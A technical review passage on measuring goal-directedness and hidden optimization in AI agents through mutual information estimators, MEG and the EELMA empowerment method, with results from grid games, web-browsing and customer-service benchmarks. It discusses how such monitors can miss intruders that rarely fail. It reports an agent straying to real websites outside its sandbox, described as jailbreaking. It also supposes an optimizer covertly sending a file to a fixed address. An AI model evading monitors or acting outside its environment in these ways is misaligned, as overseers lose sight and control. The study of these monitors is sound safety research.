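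McAllester and Stratos accept a similar weakness in their own estimator. They write mutual information as a difference between two entropies and estimate an upper bound on each by training a model to predict the data. The difference between these estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, but it can be accurate for values too large for any guaranteed bound to reach.

Subtracting two estimates is even less reliable when the estimator has a ceiling. InfoNCE with 1,024 candidates can't give an estimate above 10 bits, so if both terms are far above that, it gives nearly 10 for each, and the difference is close to 0 even if the action has a large effect.

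### Recent estimators for high-dimensional data

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce these problems in particular settings. Ryu and colleagues modify InfoNCE by adding the possibility that none of the candidates is the true partner. This fixes the scale of the critic's scores, so they estimate how many times more common a pair is in reality than under random matching. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real pairs gives an estimate with no log₂ K ceiling. They tested the method on Gaussian variables, images of digits and numerical representations of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits and batches of 64. Its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the other methods. With batches of this size, ordinary InfoNCE cannot exceed 6 bits.

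Another approach, MINDE, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It estimates mutual information from the difference between how the model removes noise from x with and without y as an input. *InfoBridge* (2025) develops a related method and tests it on variables with up to 160 dimensions and true mutual information of up to 80, using 100,000 training samples for each test. Its estimates were the closest to the truth, while MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture the high values.

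*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network that takes a whole sample as input and outputs an estimate of the mutual information. Its training set contained 625,000 artificial examples with known mutual information. On samples of 300 to 500 pairs, its mean squared error was 0.28 for families of distributions like those in training and 8.8 for unfamiliar ones, compared with 27 and 43 for KSG. MIST is clearly better on this test, but 8.8 still means a typical error of about 3 on a scale that runs to 40. Nobody knows how closely a language model's activations resemble the training examples.

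The comparison by Foresti and colleagues used pairs of real images that shared a known amount of information. The table gives some of the errors in nats. In the digit and photograph tests, the two images shared only their class, which amounts to 2.3 nats. In the brightness test, they shared 5 nats through their brightness. "Compressed" means that a trained image classifier had first reduced each photograph to a short list of numbers.

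| Estimator | Digits, raw pixels | Brightness, raw pixels | Photographs compressed to 16 numbers | Photographs compressed to 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | numerical failure |

No method was the most accurate on every test. MINDE had the smallest error on brightness but the largest on the photographs with 16 numbers, where the much older KSG was almost perfect. Accuracy also depended on the shape of each variable's distribution. In another test, with 64-dimensional variables that shared 128 nats of mutual information, MINDE estimated about 100 nats when each variable was Gaussian. It estimated about 50 when the researchers transformed the same variables to be uniform, which leaves the mutual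 information unchanged.

Judging by the table, compressing data before estimating can also help. It worked there because the trained classifier preserved the class of each photograph, which was the only thing the members of each pair shared. An analyst looking for an unknown optimizer doesn't know what to preserve, so compression might remove the information needed to detect it.

Abdelaleem and colleagues show when a small sample can be enough. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information through 10 hidden dimensions, and their method came close to the correct value with only 256 samples. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, even 100,000 samples gave too low an estimate. The number of samples needed therefore depends more on how many dimensions relate the two variables than on how many dimensions the data has. For a hidden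 layer and an agent's later actions, nobody knows in advance how many dimensions relate them.

### Networks without randomness

Even a perfect estimate of the quantity may be useless inside an ordinary trained network, because with fixed weights and no internal randomness, each input produces exactly one set of activations.

Suppose the input x can be any number between 0 and 1, and a unit outputs x/2. The output determines every digit of x, and x has infinitely many digits, so the mutual information between input and output is infinite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) explains that the same is true of more complicated networks if their inputs and activation functions are continuous. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the value is finite in practice, but it may depend more on the number format than on what the network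 has learned.

A finite set of inputs gives a finite answer, but often an equally uninformative one. Suppose an analyst runs a network on 50,000 distinct, equally likely inputs, and no two of them produce the same activations at any layer. Each layer then identifies the input exactly, so its mutual information with the input is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, whether the network is trained or has random weights. Every layer also has the same mutual information with the agent's action, so the quantity can't show where in the network a decision takes place.

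Training a network to optimize such a quantity fails for the same reason. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, show that the objective is either infinite for almost all weights or constant over regions of them, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

None of this affects the mutual information between a language model's input and its output when the output is sampled at random. The randomness is then part of how the system works, and the true value is finite and depends on the weights.

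### The information bottleneck dispute

Measuring this quantity anyway has led to a well-known dispute. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network's layers gained information about the input in the first phase of training and lost some of it in the second. They proposed that this compression explained why networks generalise to new data. The idea was part of the information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps what is relevant to the task and discards the rest.

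Their network was deterministic and had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true mutual information was probably close to 12 bits throughout. Their estimates changed because they sorted each unit's activation into one of 30 bins before counting. The units used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result and then replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers, although the networks still learned the task. They explained why with a model of a single tanh unit. As the unit's weight grows from a small value, its activations first spread over more bins, so the binned information rises. Once the weight is large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so almost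 all the inputs fall into the two outermost bins and the binned information drops to about 1 bit.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed that bin size could also change the curves. As the bins became smaller, the measured information approached its constant true value. They concluded that the binned quantity measures how tightly the network clusters its activations for inputs of the same class. So the earlier experiments had detected a real change in clustering, not a loss of mutual information.

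Adding noise to the activations also gives a finite value, but that value depends on how much noise the analyst adds. If a unit's activations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mutual information is 3.3 bits. If the analyst then multiplies the unit's output by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the same noise now gives 6.6 bits. Saxe and colleagues make this point with a family of linear networks that behave identically but have different mutual information with their input.

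Goldfeld and colleagues avoid some of this arbitrariness by making noise part of the network during both training and use. On handwritten digits, networks with noise of 0.05 or 0.1 made about 50 errors, the same as a network without noise, but noise of 0.5 raised this to about 2,200. Their noisy networks sometimes compressed and sometimes didn't, and the mutual information followed the clustering in both cases. For one experiment, their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an acceptable error in measuring the mutual information, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that this approach differs from earlier work, which used binning or noise only for measurement.

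Later work by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that some ways of binning support the bottleneck claims and others contradict them. An analyst who bins a network's activations to look for an optimizer could likewise get a result that depends on the binning. The bin size or noise level is part of the quantity being measured, so the analyst should fix it in advance, along with the variables, and then repeat the measurement at several other sizes or levels.

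### Checks to run

The easiest check is to shuffle the data, pairing each state with an action from a randomly chosen other occasion. This makes the true mutual information 0 but leaves the states and actions themselves unchanged. In the example with 100 values each, shuffled samples would also give about 0.8 bits, so the original estimate would not be evidence that actions depend on states. Many shuffles can also serve as the null models for a p-value. For a conditional quantity such as effective empowerment, the analyst should shuffle actions only among occasions with the same state.

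Data recorded over time needs more care because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Swapping whole episodes preserves this resemblance. For the streetlamp on a timer, swapping whole days of its switching records would barely change the mutual information with daylight, which correctly suggests that the lamp doesn't respond to each day's light.

Shuffled data can't reveal a ceiling on an estimator, because their true mutual information is always 0. The analyst therefore also needs data whose mutual information is known and positive. One way to get them is to keep the agent's real states but replace its actions with those of a simple script. If the script copies one evenly split feature of the state 80% of the time and reverses it otherwise, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, as for the 80% mouse. If it copies 12 independent, evenly split features without error, the mutual information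 is 12 bits, and InfoNCE with 1,024 candidates will underestimate it because its estimates can't exceed 10 bits. Foresti and colleagues create image data with known mutual information by choosing two related labels and then drawing a random image for each. The known values should cover the range the analyst expects, and the test data should go through the same compression and training as the real data.

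When no true value is available, an estimator should at least be self-consistent. *DEMI* (2020) describes three tests of this that Song and Ermon proposed, using images with some rows hidden. First, the estimated information about the full image should never fall as more rows are revealed, and it should be 0 when all rows are hidden. Second, adding another copy of the image with even more rows hidden should not change the estimate, because that copy contains nothing new. Third, the estimate for two unrelated images together should be twice the estimate for one. Song and Ermon found that existing estimators failed the second and third tests, and Gritsai and colleagues report that MIST fails them too.

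Comparing estimates across sample sizes can reveal bias. Abdelaleem and colleagues divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the mutual information from each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extend the line back to zero parts, which corresponds to an unlimited sample. If the trend curves strongly, they recommend reporting that the estimate failed. On 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images that shared 3.3 bits, the method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

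A stable estimate can still be wrong. If the true mutual information is well above 7 bits, an InfoNCE estimate with 128 candidates stays near 7 bits however much data the analyst adds, so the analyst also has to increase the number of candidates.

Neural estimators also need several random seeds, because a critic's result depends on its starting weights and the order of its training data. Foresti and colleagues averaged over 10 seeds in their artificial tests, and Ryu and colleagues over 20 runs. New seeds on the same data measure only the variation from training the critic, so the analyst should also collect fresh episodes from the agent. The reported average should include every run, because keeping only the highest of ten would be another way of searching for a positive result.

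## What the measures showed on real agents

Two research groups have computed these measures for agents that act over many steps. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for simulated agents on a small grid. Song and colleagues estimated effective empowerment for language models that played games, browsed websites and used customer service tools.

### Computing MEG over many steps

The mouse made a single move, so one formula gave the whole family of imaginary mice that pursue the cheese with varying competence. When an agent makes many moves, the value of each depends on what the agent will do afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with soft value iteration, an algorithm that starts at the last step and works backwards. It assigns a value to each action d in each state s at step t:

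Qₜ(s,d) = E[Uₜ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(s′,d′))].

Here Uₜ is the utility at that step, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions d′ available there. At the last step, the value is the utility. When β is large, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action. When β is smaller, the term is also higher if there are several good actions to choose from. The imaginary agent with competence β takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Qₜ(s,d)).

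The algorithm then looks for the β that best predicts the real agent. It compares the average utility that the real and imaginary agents collect, raises β if the real agent collects more, lowers β if it collects less, and repeats. This works because the difference between the two averages is exactly the slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β. The accuracy has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a β that is only locally best. For a perfect agent, β would grow forever, but the score approaches a finite value.

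If the goal is unknown, a small neural network replaces the utility function and assigns a utility to every state. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. Each adjustment tends to raise the utility of states the real agent visits more often than the imaginary one does. This search can miss the best weights, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG such a network could give.

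### Random moves in CliffWorld

The test environment, CliffWorld, is a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one extra square up. The agent gains 10 points at the goal square, loses 10 at a cliff square and loses 1 at any other square. For the known-goal score, MacDermott and colleagues used these points as the utility function. For the unknown-goal score, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

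In the first experiment, each agent moved at random on a fixed share of its steps, from 10% to 90%, and took the best action on the rest. The scores below are in nats, summed over all the steps of a run.

| Random actions | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The known-goal score is surprisingly low for an agent that behaves optimally on 90% of its steps. Agents that never moved at random scored between 16.8 and 37.8 in the second experiment.

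The likely reason is that MEG's imaginary agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the real agent was equally prone to both. Suppose an agent faces two choices, each between a right and a wrong option, and picks the wrong one 5% of the time in both. One mistake loses 1 point and the other loses 10. The best-fitting imaginary agent makes the 1-point mistake 40% of the time and the 10-point mistake 1.5% of the time. It predicts the agent's behaviour poorly, so the MEG is 0.92 bits, compared with 2 bits for an agent that makes no mistakes. A utility function that penalised both mistakes equally would predict the same behaviour better, giving a MEG of 1.43 bits.

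The same effect could explain why the unknown-goal score was ten times the known-goal score. The network could learn a utility function that fitted the agent's errors, even though the agent was built to pursue the original points. A low score for the right goal may therefore mean only that the agent's mistakes don't fit MEG's model of competence.

### Easier goals

The second experiment used only optimal agents but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, along the top row and down the far column.

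| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more than one goal square, the known-goal score is roughly half as high, while the unknown-goal score hardly changes. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a visitor faces eight doors, one of which hides a prize, and opens the right one. Only one door fits the goal of getting a prize, so the goal predicts the choice perfectly and the MEG is 3 bits. If four doors hide prizes and the visitor always opens the nearest of them, the most random way to be sure of a prize is to pick any of the four with equal chance. This predicts the visitor's door with probability 1/4, twice as good as a uniform guess among all eight, so the MEG is 1 bit. The goal of opening that particular door still scores 3 bits.

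MacDermott and colleagues found the same thing when they plotted where the agents spent their time. With four goal squares, the agent headed for the same part of the goal region as before, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one it was given. They interpret the falling score as a loss of evidence, since a good result is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well at the task.

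The unknown-goal score stayed high, which is reassuring for someone looking for an unknown optimizer, but the goal the search finds may not be the one the agent was built for. The search also fell short of the maximum possible score. With one goal square, it averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward. A network of this size should be able to represent that reward on a grid of 40 squares, so a complete search over such networks should have scored at least 37.8.

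These results support a claim of goal-directedness for agents whose goals the researchers already knew, but not a claim of internal search. A policy in CliffWorld is in effect a table that gives a move for each square, and nothing in the table generates or compares options. The experiments also don't establish the false alarm rate, because the only aimless behaviour came from random moves, and MEG gives a uniformly random policy a score of zero by construction. A better control would be an agent that follows an arbitrary fixed rule, such as a randomly chosen move for each square that never changes.

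### What it would take to use MEG on a larger system

The algorithm needs access to the agent's environment. A log of past behaviour is enough to calculate how well a given imaginary agent predicts the real one, but the algorithm also has to calculate how much utility the imaginary agent would collect, which means running it in that environment. For an agent that works inside a company's computer network, this would require a realistic simulation of the network.

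The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Exact soft value iteration calculates a value for every action in every state. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but if each possible text is a state, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ states for texts of only 20 tokens. Sampling could replace the exact calculation, but the result for an unknown goal would then be only an approximate lower bound. They say larger experiments are needed to find out how serious the problem is.

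An agent's MEG score also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two agents might make the same move everywhere except on the starting square, where one turns left and the other right. If they then stay in different parts of the environment, their scores can differ by any amount, although their policies are almost identical. For the same reason, a score from testing may not hold after deployment, when the agent meets different situations. The score also depends on the choice of outcome variable, which is why the repairer and the bungler looked equally aimless when only their tool calls counted.

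### How EELMA estimates influence

Song and colleagues call their method EELMA, short for Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It needs no utility function and no simulation, only records of what the agent saw and did. Song and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Record many runs and cut them into triples, each made up of a state, the action taken there and a later state.
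2. Convert each text into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model, and compress the list to 32 numbers with a small trainable layer.
3. Train two critics with InfoNCE on batches of 256 triples. Both have to pick the true later state out of a line-up that includes later states from other runs. One critic sees only the present state, and the other sees the action as well.
4. For each triple, subtract the first critic's score for the true later state from the second's, and average the differences.

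The difference estimates how much the action raised the probability of the later state. An action that doubled this probability scores 1 bit. The analyst can average the difference over a whole dataset to score an agent, or over every use of one action to score that action. With 256 candidates, each InfoNCE test can measure at most 8 bits, which may shrink the difference when the present state alone is almost enough to identify which run a later state came from.

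### Checking the estimates on two games

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two games small enough that they could calculate the values by counting. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid with four boxes and had to reach a randomly chosen square. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods, with 81 possible arrangements. Across individual states, EELMA's estimates correlated strongly with those values.

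The typical error was 0.06 bits in Gridworld and 0.16 bits in Tower of Hanoi, where the average score was only about 0.3 bits. The counted values are themselves estimates from a limited number of runs, and counting biases them upward, so the agreement shows only that the two methods produce similar values on the same data.

The scores also made sense within the games. An agent shut in by immovable boxes, with only two squares to move between, scored close to zero. An open route raised the score, and pushable boxes raised it further. Moves that the rules allowed scored higher than forbidden moves, which changed nothing. When Song and colleagues instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate the scores from the definition of empowerment and statistics about each state, its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

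To test EELMA on ordinary language, a small model rewrote each state in varied words. Counting then failed, because every new wording counted as a new state. EELMA still worked well in Gridworld, where its average score barely changed, from 0.149 to 0.155 bits. For Tower of Hanoi, the results conflict. One comparison gives a typical error of 0.13 bits on the rewritten states, about the same as before the rewriting. Another shows the average score falling from 0.22 to 0.03 bits, when the counted value was 0.30. An average that is 0.27 bits too low is hard to reconcile with a typical error of half that size. Some of the rewritten states were garbled, including one that described four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", so the rewriting itself may have removed some of the information.

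### Removing the written reasoning

Song and colleagues then changed the agents themselves. They normally instructed the model to write out its reasoning before choosing each action. When they removed this instruction, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its three previous responses raised the score in Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. In all these comparisons, agents that scored higher also tended to earn more reward.

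Removing the reasoning has a large effect, which is good evidence that the written text changes what the agent can bring about, but weaker evidence of search. The model might use the text to compare several moves, or just to keep track of where the boxes are. Even if it does use the text to search, some of that search happens in the text and not inside the network.

A score near zero is ambiguous. An agent scores zero if its actions have no effect, as when it bumps into the same box at every step, but also if it always makes the single best move, because the state then determines its action. The reward shows that the agents without written reasoning scored near zero because their actions had no effect.

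### Why competent agents did not score zero

The best agents in these experiments had some of the highest scores, though they should have scored close to zero by the logic that gave the cheese-seeking mouse no effective empowerment. This seems to be because EELMA doesn't use the agent's goal in its estimate.

This is clearest in Gridworld. The target square changes from run to run, and the agent learns the target's location from its initial instructions. Its observations at each step give only the positions of the agent and the boxes. Suppose the agent stands in the middle of an empty grid and the target is equally likely to be directly above, below, left or right. If the agent always goes straight to the target, the target's location completely determines its move. An observer who doesn't know that location sees four equally likely moves that lead to four different places, and can measure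 as much as 2 bits.

In Tower of Hanoi, the agent's prompt repeats the target arrangement at every step, but the states that Song and colleagues compare seem to contain only the current arrangement. On the websites, the prompt also keeps the task separate from the page, and EELMA works from the pages. A competent agent's moves can therefore look random, just as the moody mouse's purposeful moves did to anyone who could not see its mood. The recorded state also leaves out the agent's memory and written reasoning, which can add to the apparent randomness in the same way.

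The theory behind the method supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves its link between effective empowerment and reward by averaging over many possible rewards. Song and colleagues adapt the proof, and one step in it shows that actions can carry no more information about distant future states than they carry about the reward function. If the reward function is the same in every run, actions carry no information about it, so they must also carry none about distant future states.

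This matters for detection because an optimizer that training produced by accident might pursue the same objective whatever task it was given. If an agent ended every task by sending the same file to the same address, that action would be fully predictable and would add nothing to its score. An analyst could also raise the score of an unchanged agent by giving it a wider variety of tasks. To test the explanation, an analyst could add the goal to the recorded state and run EELMA again. If it is correct, the scores of competent agents should fall sharply, while those of agents that act at random should stay about the same.

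### Websites

WebArena, a benchmark for web browsing, contains working imitations of a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on it. They measured success with a discounted reward, which decreases as an agent needs more steps.

On three of the four sites, effective empowerment correlated strongly with discounted reward (0.83 to 0.94). On the fourth, a shopping site, the two were unrelated. Tasks there often involve reasoning about prices, and Song and colleagues suggest that difficulty with this reasoning limited performance more than difficulty navigating the site did.

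These correlations are each based on only four models, so they are fragile. They also depend on the discounting, as the forum results for three of the models show.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

Although o3 completed the most tasks, it scored no higher than GPT-4o-mini, which completed less than a third as many. GPT-4o received a higher reward than o3 because it was quicker when it succeeded.

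When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, EELMA's rank correlation with reward fell to 0.39. If the 16 points were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16), did worse. EELMA may therefore help rank agents on the same site, but there is little reason to think a threshold chosen on one site would work on another.

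The clearest false reading came from Qwen2.5-32B, the model that often left the forum for outside websites. It scored about as high there as GPT-4o-mini and o3 but did poorly at the tasks. More than half of its outside visits were to the real Reddit, and others were to blank pages or Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking but also say the model seemed to confuse the imitation forum with the real Reddit. The score was misleading as a sign of competence, though it correctly reflected the model's influence over which pages came next.

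### Invalid tool calls

A similar failure occurred on τ-bench, which simulates customer service by having the agent use software tools to handle requests such as changing a booking. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On airline tasks, the scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did the rewards, but three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. All three models completed only 3% to 7% of the retail tasks, and their scores fell with size because the smaller models invented a variety of tool calls that did not exist.

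*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the quantity in a way that makes the reason easy to see:

I(D;T|S) = H(T|S) − H(T|S,D).

The first term is high if many different things might happen next, and the second is low if the action determines which one does. Suppose a model chooses at random among eight invalid calls, each with its own error message. The call determines which of the eight messages comes next, so the effective empowerment is 3 bits. A model that always makes the one correct call scores 0. Merging all error messages into a single outcome would remove the 3 bits, but the analyst would have to know beforehand which messages don't matter.

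When an agent's goals are recorded, goal revelation is a better way to filter out such readings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it as the mutual information between an agent's goal and its path through the environment. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, so invented calls unrelated to the request would not count. They also prove a lower bound that requires only the agent's success rate and the rate expected by chance. The same formula certified state dependence for a choice that succeeds or fails. An agent that completes 14% of its tasks when chance would complete 1% reveals at least 0.36 bits about its goals. Unlike effective empowerment alone, the bound supports a claim that the agent is directed towards its assigned tasks, but it can't be used to find goals that nobody has listed.

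### Logging in

The experiment closest to detecting a hidden optimizer tested whether agents would log in to a restricted part of a website. Agents normally start WebArena's administration tasks already logged in. Song and colleagues removed the automatic log-in, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. The benchmark's standard instructions give that page's location, so logging in broke no rule. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini never did.

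They then compared the scores of individual typing actions. Averaged by run, correct entries scored 0.27 bits and incorrect ones −0.09 bits. The difference was significant for passwords, but not for usernames, of which only 22 were wrong. The log-in itself earned no reward, and nobody had specified it as a target for EELMA. Song and colleagues conclude that the method could help monitor agents for actions that gain control, without a list of those actions.

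That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers knew which actions were log-ins and compared the averages of labelled groups, but a monitor has to pick such actions out from everything else an agent does. GPT-4o's average over all its actions was 0.46 bits on the ordinary version of the same site. A threshold low enough to catch the log-ins might therefore also flag much of the agent's normal work, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate set-ups. The negative scores are also a problem, because the true quantity can't be below zero. The estimates for incorrect entries must have been wrong by about 0.1 bits on average, more than a third of the score for correct ones.

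The quantity itself is also a problem, because a correct password scores highly only if the agent often gets it wrong. Suppose an agent at the log-in page types a correct password with probability p, and what happens later depends only on whether it gets in. A successful attempt then scores log₂(1/p). GPT-4o's password entries were correct 48% of the time, which would give about 1.1 bits. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would score only 0.01 bits for the same action, because anyone who saw it reach the page would already expect it to get in. The measure would therefore make intruders much harder to notice if they rarely fail.

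The age of the models matters because of this dependence on failure. By late 2026, GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 are all several generations old, and the three OpenAI models completed only 5% to 17% of the tasks on each WebArena site. Stronger agents make fewer errors, so less of their score will come from random variation and more from the variety of their assigned goals. This could strengthen or weaken the correlations that Song and colleagues report, and no one appears to have repeated the measurements on newer models.

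No EELMA result establishes by itself that an agent's actions depend on the state, that the agent is goal-directed, or that it searches internally. EELMA measures how actions affect later states, whereas state dependence is about how states affect actions. The link with reward is evidence that some agents were goal-directed, but the reward alone would have been enough evidence of that. The calculation doesn't take into account whether an agent searches internally.

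### Later work

Researchers have since used empowerment mostly to build or describe agents, not to find optimizers in them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it to train a coding assistant, which suggests code that the human can accept or reject before typing more. In *Active Inference* (2026), a simulated agent can visit a cue before choosing between two options that might bring cheese or a shock. The cue gives it 1 bit of information and raises its empowerment, because each action then leads to a distinct state. The researchers calculate this from a model of the agent they wrote themselves.

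In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) programmed agents to maximise empowerment on a 5-by-5 grid with two food sources. The agents mostly stayed near one source, where they had more control over what they would observe. Someone who saw only their movements could easily conclude that their goal was the food.

MEG has been used less. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's actual performance with the performance its capabilities would allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares an agent's moves on a grid with those of an optimal policy, and examines the model's internal representations. Both cite MacDermott and colleagues, but neither calculates MEG, and there appears to be no published MEG score for a language model agent.

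## Measuring inside the network

None of the measurements on real agents could detect an internal search, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Any score computed from positions and moves depends only on how often each position occurs and how likely each move is in that position. The table of memorised chess moves and the engine that plays identically therefore get the same score, which gives an analyst no evidence about which of the two was measured.

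### Tables too big to store

One reply is that no real network could hold such a table. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Sokoban in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Even with no inner walls, the boxes, targets and agent can be arranged in about 24 trillion ways. A table listing one of four moves for each arrangement would take 48 trillion bits. That is nearly 14,000 times what the 109 million weights of the chess network Leela would take up at 32 bits each. A post summarised in *Our Writings*, a list of work on the theory of agents, argues more generally that a table with enough entries needs a longer program than one that just computes the function.

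A network too small to hold a lookup table has to compress it, but many mechanisms can do that without search, including rules of thumb. For example, a table of sums for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, while the addition method children learn at school fits on a page and never compares alternatives.

The reply would be stronger if competent behaviour usually came from a particular kind of structure. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, describes the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has agent-like structure. If this is mostly true, observing a system's behaviour would bound how agentic it is inside. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without having an agent's structure, and Dovetail argues that these would be less dangerous. The conjecture has not yet been stated precisely, so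 it can't provide an error rate for a detector.

Another reply is to test the system in new situations, where it can't rely on memorised answers. This can rule out a table of the training examples, but not rules of thumb, which also carry over to new cases. A more interesting test is to give the system extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their Sokoban network solves 4.7% more levels when it receives the first observation ten times before it has to move. A table that lists a move for each board would gain nothing from the delay, so the result makes planning more likely. It doesn't prove that the network plans, because a larger table that listed a move for every sequence of observations would show the same gain.

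The remaining reply is to measure internal variables. The argument doesn't apply to such measurements, because the table and the engine differ inside, but the analyst then has to find a quantity that is high for search and low for everything else.

### Entropy lost between input and output

The most obvious measure is the reduction in entropy from the network's input, treated as the initial state, to its output, treated as the final state. But a network can reduce entropy without searching for anything. For example, an image classifier that sorts 50,000 different, equally likely images into ten equally common classes reduces entropy by 12.3 bits, from 15.6 to 3.3.

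| System given 50,000 equally likely inputs | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Network that always gives the same label | 0 | 15.6 |
| Accurate classifier with ten labels | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| Chess engine whose choices are spread evenly over 1,000 moves | 10.0 | 5.6 |

The only system here that searches has the lowest score, and a network that ignores its input has the highest. The score also doesn't separate trained networks from untrained ones, because any function from these images to ten labels removes at least 12.3 bits, even one computed with random weights. Tracking the information loss from layer to layer doesn't help, because the layers of a deterministic network often all carry the same information about the input. In that case, the whole loss comes at the last step, when the network reduces its activations to a single answer.

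A more promising measure is the entropy of a probability distribution over a search's candidates, computed for one input at a time. A search begins with several candidates and ends with one, so this entropy should fall as the computation proceeds, for example from 3 bits with eight equally good candidates to 1 bit with two.

The analyst needs to read that distribution from the activations. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) does something similar for a language model that reasons in hidden states instead of written words. At each step, it decodes the probabilities for the first token of the text that the hidden state would produce, and calculates their entropy. This can differ from the entropy over plans, because two plans that begin with the same token would give 0 bits, while one plan with two equally likely first tokens would give 1 bit.

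The entropy also need not fall steadily. *Think or Not?* (2025) found that the entropy over possible answers fell along written reasoning traces that led to correct answers. On ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers, it first rose and then fell, perhaps because the early steps made the model less sure of its first guess. Entropy can also fall without search. For example, as a classifier adds up evidence for "cat" and "dog", its entropy falls from 1 bit towards 0.

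### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's move-choosing network is a good place to try these ideas because researchers have located look-ahead in it by other means. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. To do activation patching, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, replaced the original run's activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered run, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln[p/(1 − p)].

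Patching the square where the player's second move would land (the third move of the line, counting the opponent's reply) mattered much more than patching most other squares. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

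They also found an attention head (a component that copies information between squares) that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

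Mutual information would have added little here, because a random network's activations as a whole usually carry as much information about the third move as the trained network's do. Training changed how easily a simple decoder can extract that information.

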